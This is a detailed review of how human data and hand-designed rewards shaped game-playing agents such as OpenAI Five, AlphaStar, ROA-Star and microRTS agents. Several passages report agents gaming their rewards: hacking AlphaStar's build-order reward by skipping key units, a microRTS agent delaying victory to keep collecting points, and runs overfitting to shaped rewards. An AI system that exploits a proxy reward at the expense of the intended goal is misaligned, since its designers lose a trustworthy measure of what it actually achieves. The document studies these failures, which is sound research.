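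The scripts were mostly left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gradually gave it control of more. This was risky because an agent that uses a new action badly at first may learn never to use it, and so never discover when it helps. When OpenAI first let the network decide on buybacks, it did so in all training games at once. Heroes on both teams misused buybacks, and the agent started adapting the rest of its strategy to games full of bad buybacks. OpenAI then introduced the change gradually, starting from 0% of games. Berner and colleagues believe the agent could eventually have outplayed the remaining scripts too, but they saw no need to remove them once it was superhuman.

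AlphaStar's human input came mainly from replays. Training on the 16,000 wins by top players raised the supervised agent's win rate against StarCraft II's built-in Elite opponent from 87% to 96% in Protoss games. Human games also influenced the network's design, because DeepMind chose and tuned its components by how well they worked in supervised learning. Even the agent that DeepMind trained without human data for its ablation presumably used a network chosen for how well it imitated people.

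Designers also decided what both networks could observe. Neither had to interpret screen pixels. OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values describing the game, and AlphaStar received a map and a list of up to 512 units and other objects. AlphaStar's list included facts that human players have to infer or remember, such as how soon a visible enemy could attack again.

### Did OpenAI Five use no human data?

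Berner and colleagues write in one appendix that OpenAI Five trained "without any human gameplay data", but they note an exception in a footnote to another appendix. During training, the program removed some items from each hero's item list and inserted others sampled from the items people usually buy for that hero. They describe this as the only part of the system that relies on data from human games.

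The exception is small because the sampled purchases gave the agent practice using and facing a wider range of items but did not show it how a person would use them. If people often bought an item for escaping, for example, OpenAI Five would meet opponents who carried it, but it still had to learn from self-play how to catch them. The claim is therefore slightly too strong, but it is correct that OpenAI Five did not learn by imitation.

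An agent can also use human knowledge without training on human data. A hand-written item list contains no data from games, but it can save the agent from having to discover a sensible order of purchases.

The same distinction applies to training from random weights. Rerun started from scratch and overtook OpenAI Five, so the network did not need to inherit skill from an earlier agent. But Rerun used code that OpenAI had improved over ten months, and Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained it without the lessons they had learned from the first run.

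### How general were the methods?

Vinyals and colleagues write that they chose "general-purpose learning methods that are in principle applicable to other complex domains". This claim is about whether other researchers could reuse the methods, so it can be true even if AlphaStar contains a lot of knowledge about StarCraft. They admit that choosing what z records took such knowledge, and that their form of imitation learning works only where people have already produced many demonstrations.

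Berner and colleagues at OpenAI hypothesise that their methods can solve any zero-sum game between two teams, as long as researchers can simulate it on a large enough scale. But they also say that their additional rewards were important for successful training, so researchers would probably need to write a new list of rewards for a new game.

The two approaches would therefore suit different games. For a new game with few players, an expert could still write rewards like OpenAI's, but DeepMind would have no archive of replays to imitate. Its approach is a better fit for a game with a long history and many competing strategies.

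Another reason to use human games, according to Choi, is that agents that never interact with people may learn strategies that don't work against them. OpenAI Five is a partial counterexample, since it learned from self-play and beat the world champions. But OpenAI had also varied the heroes' items and starting strength during training, partly to prepare the agent for the variety of human play. We can't tell how well it would have done against people without that variation.

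### The argument over learning from scratch

The broader argument had begun with Go. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero says that the program started *tabula rasa*, as a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called this overstated. (Marcus uses "AlphaStar" as a collective name for DeepMind's Go and chess programs, a year before DeepMind gave the name to its StarCraft agent.)

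Marcus describes an agent's abilities as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing information, k for built-in knowledge, and e for experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except e. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games, but its programmers gave it the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and a network suited to finding patterns on a board. Marcus also points out that most of the paper's authors knew Go well, and that one was a four-time European champion.

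By this standard, neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar was a blank slate. Both had built-in learning algorithms (a) and hand-designed descriptions of the game (r). OpenAI's item lists and DeepMind's choice of what to record in z count as built-in knowledge (k). The replays are harder to place because they count as experience, but human players had that experience, not AlphaStar. AlphaStar could therefore have less built-in knowledge than OpenAI Five and still draw more on human knowledge overall.

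Marcus wants AI researchers to build in more knowledge, but he complains that they often fail to acknowledge what they have already built in, which makes learning look more powerful than it is. If AlphaGo Zero needed a search method designed for games like Go, its success does not show that the same program could learn a very different task.

Marcus quotes an email from Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, who thought most people in the field regarded hand-written rules as useful engineering that contributes little to a theory of general intelligence. OpenAI's scripts fit this description. They helped OpenAI Five beat Team OG, but their use left open whether an agent could have learned to choose items.

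François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to using such matches as evidence of progress towards general intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can build in knowledge of it or let the system practise for as long as it takes. OpenAI Five practised for 45,000 years of game time and still played only a restricted version of Dota 2. Removing every reward except the one for winning would not answer this objection, because the agent would then need even more practice at the same game.

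Chollet also calls OpenAI Five brittle, saying that non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release. Very few teams did so, since at most 13 of its 42 public losses were to a team that had already beaten it.

### Are a few dozen numbers trivial?

One defence of OpenAI Five is that its designers supplied very little compared with what it learned. They chose 21 reward weights and a few rules for adjusting them, while training set about 159 million parameters. They did not specify how the heroes should surround an enemy or when they should abandon a tower.

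Comparing the number of reward weights with the number of parameters does little to show how much each contributed, because a single weight can influence every game the agent plays. Leaving out the reward for gold, for example, would have removed only one number, but the agent would have lost a signal it received every few seconds. Choosing which events to reward also takes knowledge, which the count doesn't measure.

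The volume of data can be just as misleading for AlphaStar. If the 971,000 replays lasted about ten minutes each, they contain roughly 18 years of play. DeepMind's training program processed about 50,000 decisions per second for each agent and used each decision twice. A decision covered 0.37 seconds of game time on average, so over 44 days each agent learned from about 1,100 years of its own play. Human games made up only a percent or two of the total, yet imitating them made the largest difference in DeepMind's ablation.

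### Human knowledge as scaffolding

A different defence is that researchers need human knowledge at first but can remove it later. DeepMind had done this in Go, where AlphaGo began with human games and AlphaGo Zero did without them. The AlphaGo Zero paper, as Marcus quotes it, says that learning without human games took only a few more hours and led to much better play in the end.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make better use of growing computing power usually end up overtaking systems built around researchers' own understanding of a task. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, replied that Sutton's examples came from closed-ended tasks such as games and speech recognition, so the lesson might not hold elsewhere. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are closed-ended in the same sense, so his objection gives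 little reason to doubt that the lesson applies to them.

It matters what a system has left when researchers remove the human data. AlphaGo Zero kept its search, but AlphaStar had nothing comparable without human games. OpenAI had handed some scripted decisions to the network, but it kept the shaped reward until the end. In 2019, neither team had shown that its system could reach the top level of its game without this human input.

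Sutton returned to the subject with David Silver, who led work on AlphaGo and co-led AlphaStar. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience instead of human data. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* reports that they date the start of this era to AlphaProof, a 2024 DeepMind system that learned mathematics by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this idea, according to the blog post *Learning from experience* (2026).

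Silver and Sutton want these agents to learn from grounded rewards, which come from measurable events in the agent's environment rather than a person's opinion of its actions. By this definition, OpenAI Five's rewards were mostly grounded, because the game measures gold, health and tower damage. AlphaStar's reward for winning was also grounded, but its pseudo-rewards depended on what a human player had done in another game.

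A grounded reward can still contain a lot of human knowledge, since somebody has to decide which measurements matter. Silver and Sutton propose a system in which people set a broad goal and a lower-level reward function selects and combines the grounded signals that serve it. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, another blog post, objects that they don't explain how the system would choose these signals or settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's designers made both kinds of decision by hand, for example by setting a tower's worth at several hundred gold.

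### Measuring what the designers supplied

The simplest measure of how much human knowledge went into each system is the number of choices people made. OpenAI's scripts contain many more than its rewards do. The ability orders for 17 heroes alone have a few hundred entries, counting one each time a hero improves an ability. DeepMind's designers made fewer choices about how to play than OpenAI's, but AlphaStar drew on far more choices made by other people. If each player in the 971,000 replays took only 1,000 actions, AlphaStar had about two billion human actions to learn from.

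Counting the choices wrongly treats them all as equally important. OpenAI penalized a hero more for spending a minute in the wrong lane than it rewarded the hero for winning, but removing the lane assignments made little difference. A better measure is how much weaker an agent is when researchers train it without a particular kind of help.

TrueSkill and Elo numbers can't be compared directly, but we can convert both into expected results. In OpenAI's small experiments, the team with the shaped reward would beat the win-only team in about 98% of games. In DeepMind's ablation, the agent with all its human data would have an expected score of about 97% against the agent with none. Expected scores this close to 100% are a poor guide to the size of a gap. Although the two figures are almost equal, OpenAI's win-only team could consistently beat a hand-written bot, while DeepMind's agent without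 human data could hardly play.

DeepMind's experiment removed all the human games, but the agents OpenAI rewarded only for winning still had their item lists, ability orders and courier script. OpenAI never reported an experiment without the scripts, so how much they contributed to the agents' skill is unknown.

Researchers can also measure how much training time the help saves. OpenAI's one-against-one bot learned about ten times more slowly when it was rewarded only for winning. AlphaStar has no such figure because the agent without human data never caught up, and more training might or might not have closed the gap. A full account should also include the time people spent, such as the months OpenAI's engineers worked on scripts and the years of play in DeepMind's replays.

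None of these measures shows what the help prevented an agent from learning. OpenAI's scripts ruled out some strategies. If an opponent's line-up called for an item that was not on a hero's list, OpenAI Five could not buy it, however much it trained. Its rewards were less restrictive, since a hero could still give up gold or health if that led to a larger reward later.

DeepMind's human data did not forbid any build order. The KL penalty only made it costly to depart from human habits.

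Neither laboratory measured how many strategies its agent missed as a result. One way would be to list the strategies professionals use and check how many each agent can carry out. This would reveal the limits of OpenAI's item lists fairly quickly, but it would miss strategies that no human has tried, which are the ones AlphaStar's training was most likely to discourage.

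## From 2020: later agents keep, change or drop these rewards

Two teams at the Chinese technology company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's training with much less computing power. They kept its pseudo-rewards but found that their agents often ignored the human strategy in z. Other researchers compared shaped and sparse rewards in a much smaller strategy game, which made it practical to repeat each experiment ten times.

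### Agents that stopped following z

*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that plays only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. It learned to imitate players from 309,571 replays and then trained for 33 days in a league, which learned from about a fiftieth as many decisions per second as AlphaStar's league did. Its rewards followed AlphaStar's, with each pseudo-reward active 25% of the time.

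Han and colleagues gave the pseudo-rewards only to the main agent and rewarded the exploiters just for winning. DeepMind's paper is unclear about whether AlphaStar's exploiters received pseudo-rewards. The second Tencent team also describes AlphaStar's exploiters as training without z, so they probably didn't receive them.

Imitation taught the agent to follow z's build order fairly closely. During reinforcement learning, its build orders drifted away from the human ones again, even though the pseudo-reward and a KL penalty in the first four minutes of each game both discouraged this. Eventually, changing the main agent's z had little effect on its strategy.

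The team then tried leaving the pseudo-rewards on all the time. Over two days of training, the build orders stopped drifting, but the agent improved much more slowly and had low win rates against its own earlier versions and the built-in opponents. The team went back to 25%. This result suggests that a permanent reward for following z makes winning harder, but the run also used a simpler way of choosing opponents, which may have affected the result.

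AlphaStar may have drifted in the same way. Han and colleagues counted the units in its public games and found that its Zerg agent produced only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. They point out that DeepMind never said whether the main agent still followed z strictly at the end of training. If it didn't, the pseudo-rewards limited AlphaStar's final play less than Liu feared and preserved less of its variety than DeepMind hoped.

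### A flaw in the build order reward

In 2023, the second Tencent team (Huang, Wu and colleagues) introduced ROA-Star, an agent that plays Protoss against Protoss, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*. They write that agents could easily "hack" the edit distance reward for build orders, earning much of it by producing the common units in z and skipping the critical ones.

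One of the build orders they tested shows how this can happen. It has 16 items, and its main idea is to build a Stargate, in eighth place, and then an Oracle, an air unit that the Stargate produces, in thirteenth. The other items are mostly ordinary buildings and ground units. An agent that builds everything except the Stargate and the Oracle ends at an edit distance of 2. If each step of distance is worth 1 point, the agent still earns 14 of the 16 points.

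Huang and colleagues replaced this reward for some of their exploiters. The new reward counts correct items only until the first mistake, so an agent that skipped the Stargate would earn 7 points and nothing for the eight items after it. They also added a term to the training loss that directly raises the probability of building the item the agent missed.

They tested both methods on six build orders from strategies that the main agent had trouble following. After 400 million steps with AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards, the exploiters had a success rate of 0 on the last item of every build order. With the new method, they built the last item 50% to 80% of the time when they had completed everything before it.

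This is strong evidence that AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards are a poor way to teach unfamiliar build orders, but weaker evidence about how well they work for the ordinary openings that AlphaStar had already learned by imitation. The reported success rates also reflect both the new reward and the extra training term, so we can't tell how much the reward achieved by itself.

### Giving human strategies to the exploiters

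Han and colleagues ran into a second problem when they copied AlphaStar's league, using one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. After five days, the agents mostly produced the same five types of unit, and the other Zerg units had gradually disappeared. An earlier version of the network had ended up with a similar mix after more than 20 days.

The team responded by adding more human knowledge through six extra supervised agents, trained on replays that featured particular units or strategies, such as Mutalisks (a flying unit) or an early attack with workers. Some exploiters then started from these agents instead of the general supervised agent. Agents in this league kept using a much wider range of units.

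They also wrote rules for a few critical moments. Under one rule, the agent should prepare a building for anti-air units after it sees enemy aircraft. Under another, it should make an Overseer, which detects invisible units, when the opponent seems to be preparing Lurkers. In these situations, a term in the training loss pulls the agent towards the rule's action. Han and colleagues argue that an agent would otherwise need a huge number of games to learn such a response, because it may have only one chance per game to try it.

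The resulting main agent changed its army to suit its opponent, even without a z. It produced many anti-air Hydralisks against Mutalisks, for example, and more Overseers against Lurkers. It won nine of ten games against two players in Master, the league just below Grandmaster. In the game it lost, it built Overseers against Lurkers but didn't use them well.

Unlike AlphaStar, ROA-Star gave its exploiters human strategies to practise. Huang and colleagues grouped the strategies in 120,938 replays by build order and sampled evenly from the groups, which left them with 193 versions of z. When an exploiter restarted, it usually received one z to practise until the next restart. Half of the restarts used a strategy that the main agent executed badly, and 30% used one that the main agent often won with. In the remaining restarts, the exploiter received no z.

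The researchers tested this with a series of main agents, each trained for five days on the same hardware. They measured each agent's worst-case win rate, which is its lowest win rate against any other main agent.

| Version | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| AlphaStar's method, rebuilt by the ROA-Star team | 6% |
| Plus exploiters with randomly chosen human strategies | 12% |
| Plus a model of the opponent and a reward for scouting | 19% |
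| Plus exploiters with selected human strategies | 21% |
| ROA-Star (opponent model, scouting reward and selected strategies) | 50% |

The exploiters with random strategies come closest to a direct test of the pseudo-rewards. The league already started from human play, and giving its exploiters a z and a reward for following it made the main agent harder to exploit. DeepMind's ablation had added z for the main agent instead. Both tests added z and the reward together, so the effect of the reward alone is still unknown.

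ROA-Star also faced a harder test against people than AlphaStar did in its anonymous ladder games. Three professional players each played it 20 times, and the team encouraged them to look for weaknesses and let them watch replays during the breaks. ROA-Star started well but won less often as the players learned its habits. It won 32 of the 60 games and did not have a losing record against any of the three. Against herO, then the world's second-ranked Protoss player, it won three of five games.

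ROA-Star reached this level with about a quarter as many training steps as an AlphaStar main agent, although it learned only one race and one map. Its success suggests that a few hundred well-chosen human strategies can be enough. But neither Tencent team tried training without human data, and both got better results by using it in more places.

### A reward for scouting

Critics had complained that AlphaStar hardly reacted to its opponents. Huang and colleagues therefore trained a separate network on human replays to predict what their agent, ROA-Star, can't see of its opponent, such as hidden buildings and upgrades in progress. ROA-Star receives the network's summary of the opponent as an input and gets a reward when its scouting makes the predictions more accurate.

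They measure the error with cross-entropy, which for a single prediction is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the truth. Suppose the opponent has a hidden Stargate and the network gives this a probability of 20%. The error is 1.61. If a scout then sees aircraft and the probability rises to 90%, the error falls to 0.11 and the agent earns 1.5 points, before any weighting. The full reward adds up the errors over many such predictions. The program calculates it every 30 seconds as

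max(H(now) − H(lowest), 0)

where H(now) is the current error and H(lowest) is the lowest error in the next 30 seconds.

The agent receives no penalty when the error rises. Huang and colleagues left out a penalty because the opponent's position becomes harder to predict as the game goes on, whatever the agent does. Without one, the reward is not potential-based. In theory, an agent could lose track of its opponent and find it again for another 1.5 points, much as the bicycle in the earlier example moved back and forth to collect its bonus. The researchers don't report this happening.

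The tests used the opponent model and the scouting reward together against four fixed strategies. The win rate rose from 22% to 52% against an attack with Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against the other three. The agent also discovered new enemy buildings much sooner, which the reward should encourage. But we can't tell how many of the extra wins came from scouting and how many from having the opponent model's predictions as an input.

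This reward combines OpenAI's approach with DeepMind's. Its designers chose to reward information about the opponent, as OpenAI's team had chosen to reward gold. The network then learned from human games what a hidden opponent is probably doing.

### Replays without a strategy to follow

DeepMind returned to StarCraft II with agents that had no build order to match and no pseudo-rewards. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents offline, meaning the agents learned from a fixed set of about 1.4 million recorded human games and never played during training. The only reward was the result of each game.

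Instead of z, the network received the rating of the player it was imitating. In test games, the researchers set this input to the highest value to get the agent's best play. The rating specifies how well to play but not which strategy to use.

| Agent | Elo | Win rate against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1,380 | 88% |
| Imitation, then more imitation of strong players' wins | 1,485 | 95% |
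| Imitation, then learning from results | 1,548 | 98% |
| Best offline agent | 1,578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar's final version | 2,968 | 100% |

Under the standard Elo formula, these ratings give the agent that also learned from game results an expected score of about 72% against the one that only imitated. So learning from results helped even without extra rewards. But the best offline agent was almost 1,400 points behind AlphaStar, which had played its own games during training and used far more computing power.

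Mathieu and colleagues explain that the result of a recorded game is a weak signal because a win does not mean the winner's moves were good. The winner of a game between two beginners would lose to the loser of a game between two professionals. They also trained the network with an input showing whether each player had won, then set that input to "win" when the network played. This made no difference to its play. Self-play avoids much of this problem because the agent usually faces opponents of about its own strength.

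Unlike AlphaStar, the best offline agent also used search. Before each decision, it looked ahead through some of its possible actions using a learned model of the game, which raised its rating from 1,425 to 1,578. When the researchers also trained the network to copy the results of the search, as AlphaGo Zero had done, the policy collapsed to a few actions whose value the network overestimated. In this experiment, search improved play but could not replace human games in training. An agent that could try those actions in new games might have avoided the collapse.

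Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *TacticCraft*, used human strategies to steer an already trained agent. They froze the network of DI-star, SenseTime's open-source StarCraft II agent, and added small adapters that adjust the network's choices according to nine numbers describing the desired tactic. To create examples, they had the language models GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 sort the build orders in human replays into eight tactics, such as early aggression or fast expansion, or mark them as unclear.

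The training objective used only a KL penalty, which kept the adapted agent close to the original, and included no reward for following the tactic. After 1,000 rounds of training, four versions of the adapters won 81% to 89% of their games against the strongest built-in opponent. After 7,000 rounds, the three versions with reported results won only 14% to 18%.

Ma and colleagues think the win rate fell because the agent specialised in a tactic. But their evidence that it specialised is mainly two examples of unusual play, and they don't measure how often it carried out the tactic it was given. The objective they print is also puzzling, because adapters that changed nothing would satisfy it perfectly. The win rate could have fallen simply because the adapters damaged the network. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that instructions can replace a reward for following a strategy.

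### Shaped and sparse rewards in a small game

The clearest comparison for shaped rewards comes from microRTS, a simple strategy game on a small grid. Players gather resources, build barracks, and produce workers and three types of soldier. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents on three tasks: attacking the enemy, producing soldiers, and winning a full game against an opponent that acts mostly at random.

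In the full game, the sparse reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gave 7 points for each soldier, more than the 5 points for winning. It also gave 1 point for each worker and each valid attack, and 1 point or less for gathering resources, constructing buildings and approaching the enemy base.

Huang and Ontañón also tried a method in which an auxiliary agent learns from the shaped reward and the main agent learns only from the sparse one. At first, the auxiliary agent chooses 95% of the actions, so the play is sensible enough to earn some sparse rewards for the main agent to learn from. The auxiliary agent's share then falls gradually to zero as the main agent takes over.

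The main agent has to learn from actions that the auxiliary agent chose. To correct for this, the training program multiplies each update by the main agent's probability of choosing the action divided by the auxiliary agent's. If the auxiliary agent had a 50% chance of choosing an attack and the main agent would have had a 10% chance, the attack counts for a fifth as much in the main agent's training. The program also limits the size of these corrections to keep training stable.

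The table gives the average score on the sparse reward over ten training runs. "Fast" and "slow" describe how quickly the main agent took over. Both versions also skipped updates from batches of play that contained no reward.

| Training method | Attacking | Producing soldiers | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Action guidance, fast | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
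| Action guidance, slow | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

Agents trained with only the sparse reward almost never produced a soldier and did not learn to beat even a random opponent. So without self-play or simpler actions, they needed some extra help. But the shaped reward was not enough to produce winning play, as agents trained with it averaged 0.08 in the full game, barely better than a draw.

Huang and Ontañón's recordings show why. A typical agent with the shaped reward gathered resources, built barracks, produced soldiers and attacked, but still had not won after 6,000 ticks of the game clock. An agent trained with action guidance was about to win after 440. The shaped agent could keep earning points until the game ended, and winning would have ended it. An earlier win was worth more to the main agent, because the discount factor was 0.99 and it made a decision about every ten ticks. A win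 at tick 440 kept about 64% of its value, compared with about 0.2% at tick 6,000.

OpenAI Five's reward could in theory have caused the problem that occurred in microRTS, since a team might have delayed a win to destroy more barracks. However, OpenAI's reward had two safeguards that Huang and Ontañón's lacked: its intermediate rewards shrank during the game, and each team lost whatever the other gained. The microRTS result therefore shows how badly a shaped reward can distort play, but not that OpenAI Five's play was distorted in the same way.

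When the goal was to produce soldiers, the agents with the shaped reward gathered all the available resources before producing any, probably because gathering was the easiest reward to find. The agents with fast action guidance did both at once and had three soldiers by tick 890, compared with tick 1,410 for the shaped-reward agents. The two methods have nearly the same average score, so the delay can't be seen from the score alone, though it could be fatal against an early attack.

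Action guidance did not completely remove the influence of the shaped reward. The main agent kept the habit of gathering everything first when it took over slowly, and it failed in the full game when it took over quickly. A slower takeover gave it more help from the shaped reward but also more bias, and the better choice depended on the task. Results in the full game also varied a lot between runs, and they came from play against a random opponent, which is very easy to beat.

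Huang and Ontañón suggest that action guidance could replace the human replays that AlphaStar started from. This would be much harder than in microRTS, because the auxiliary agent would first have to learn good StarCraft II play from a hand-designed reward. DeepMind tried this with the Blizzard score in 2017, but its agents did not learn to play well.

### More reward without more wins

OpenAI had one odd case in which the win rate rose but the shaped reward did not. Such mismatches between shaped reward and win rate were common in microRTS. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a later paper by Huang, Ontañón and two colleagues, reports that agents in almost all of its experiments learned to collect the shaped reward reliably. Runs that differed only in their random seed earned similar shaped rewards but could have drastically different win-loss records.

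The researchers saw the same thing when they compared two ways of controlling units. One earned a much higher shaped reward but won about as often as the other, which the researchers call overfitting to the shaped reward. A developer who watched only the total reward would have picked the wrong runs, so OpenAI's practice of tracking progress with TrueSkill looks sensible.

Overfitting did not prevent strong play. The best agent in the paper reached a win rate of 91%. It had trained against a range of opponents and, like OpenAI Five, had a filter that blocked impossible actions. A shaped reward can evidently train an agent to win most games and still be a poor measure of which of two good agents is better.

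Agents for fighting games have also needed extra rewards. *FightLadder* (2024), a set of tests for agents that learn by fighting each other, began with a reward of +1 for winning a round and −1 for losing. Standard algorithms could not learn to play well from this, so the researchers added a reward for damage dealt and a penalty for damage received. They note that changing the balance between the two makes an agent more or less aggressive. OpenAI Five's aggressive play could have come partly from a similar balance between its rewards for kills and its penalty for dying.

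The reward can also change as the agent learns. *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play* (2023) adjusted it according to what the agent saw of its opponent and whether it was winning. The researchers report that this showed which smaller tasks mattered most for winning, and that the agents coped better with new situations. If these results hold in larger games, designers could start with a rough guess at the weights and correct it later.

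### Commands without replays

A microRTS agent from October 2026 combines a shaped reward for playing well with a separate reward for following a strategy. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) used no human replays. They wrote 16 commands, such as "grow the economy", "build heavy soldiers" or "go on the offensive", and defined what the agent had to achieve to fulfil each one. The agent has four commands at a time, covering its economy, army, position and workers.

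Like AlphaStar, the agent has separate value functions for the game and for following its strategy. The difference is that the training program sets the weight of each command automatically. If λ is the weight, the program updates it with

λ ← λ + η(0.8 − success rate)

where η is a small step size. The weight rises while the agent fulfils the command less than 80% of the time and falls once it does better. An agent that already follows a command therefore has little reason to sacrifice its chances of winning for more obedience. AlphaStar's designers had to find a fixed balance between the two.

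By the end of training, all 16 commands had success rates between 75% and 100%. Leenders and colleagues then checked whether the commands changed what the agent did. They ran the trained agent to the middle of a game, changed one command, and compared the result with a game that kept the standard commands.

| Command | Success rate in training | Measurement | Standard commands | Changed command |
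|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the economy | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Build heavy soldiers | 75% | Heavy soldiers' share of new army | 0% | 100% |
| Go on the offensive | 79% | Army's position (0 = own base, 1 = enemy base) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
| Harass with workers | 79% | Workers in the enemy half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The economy and army commands worked, but the attack and harass commands had no measurable effect, even though the agent had been fulfilling them almost 80% of the time. That success rate did not prove that the agent was obeying, because it sometimes fulfilled a command just by playing normally, and the program tended to issue the attack command when it was easy to fulfil.

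The same test would have been useful for AlphaStar. DeepMind could have stopped a game, given the agent a different z, and measured how much its play changed. Han and colleagues observed that z made little difference to their main agent, so AlphaStar's play might not have changed much either.

Following a command could also badly hurt the agent's results. Against one opponent, the agent won all eight games when the researchers told it to build light soldiers and lost all eight when they told it to build heavy ones. A reward that always favoured heavy soldiers would have done great harm in these games, which is a good reason to let an agent abandon a strategy that isn't working.

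Leenders and colleagues also compared their system with an agent that had the same basic network and amount of training but no commands. The system with commands did significantly better against three of the four strongest opponents. With commands, the win rate rose from 61% to 93% against one of them, from 55% to 97% against another, and from 1% to 34% against the strongest. The system with commands also won 97 of 100 decisive games against the agent without them.

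A fixed set of commands worked about as well as choosing a strategy for each opponent, so that choice does not explain the improvement. Training with many different commands seems to have made the agent better in general, perhaps because it had to practise strategies it would otherwise have dropped. DeepMind had hoped for the same benefit from z. But each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

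This is the best evidence so far that rewarding an agent for following strategies can help it even without human games. People still chose the 16 commands, though, and microRTS has only a handful of unit types. Writing a similar list for StarCraft II would take much more knowledge of the game.
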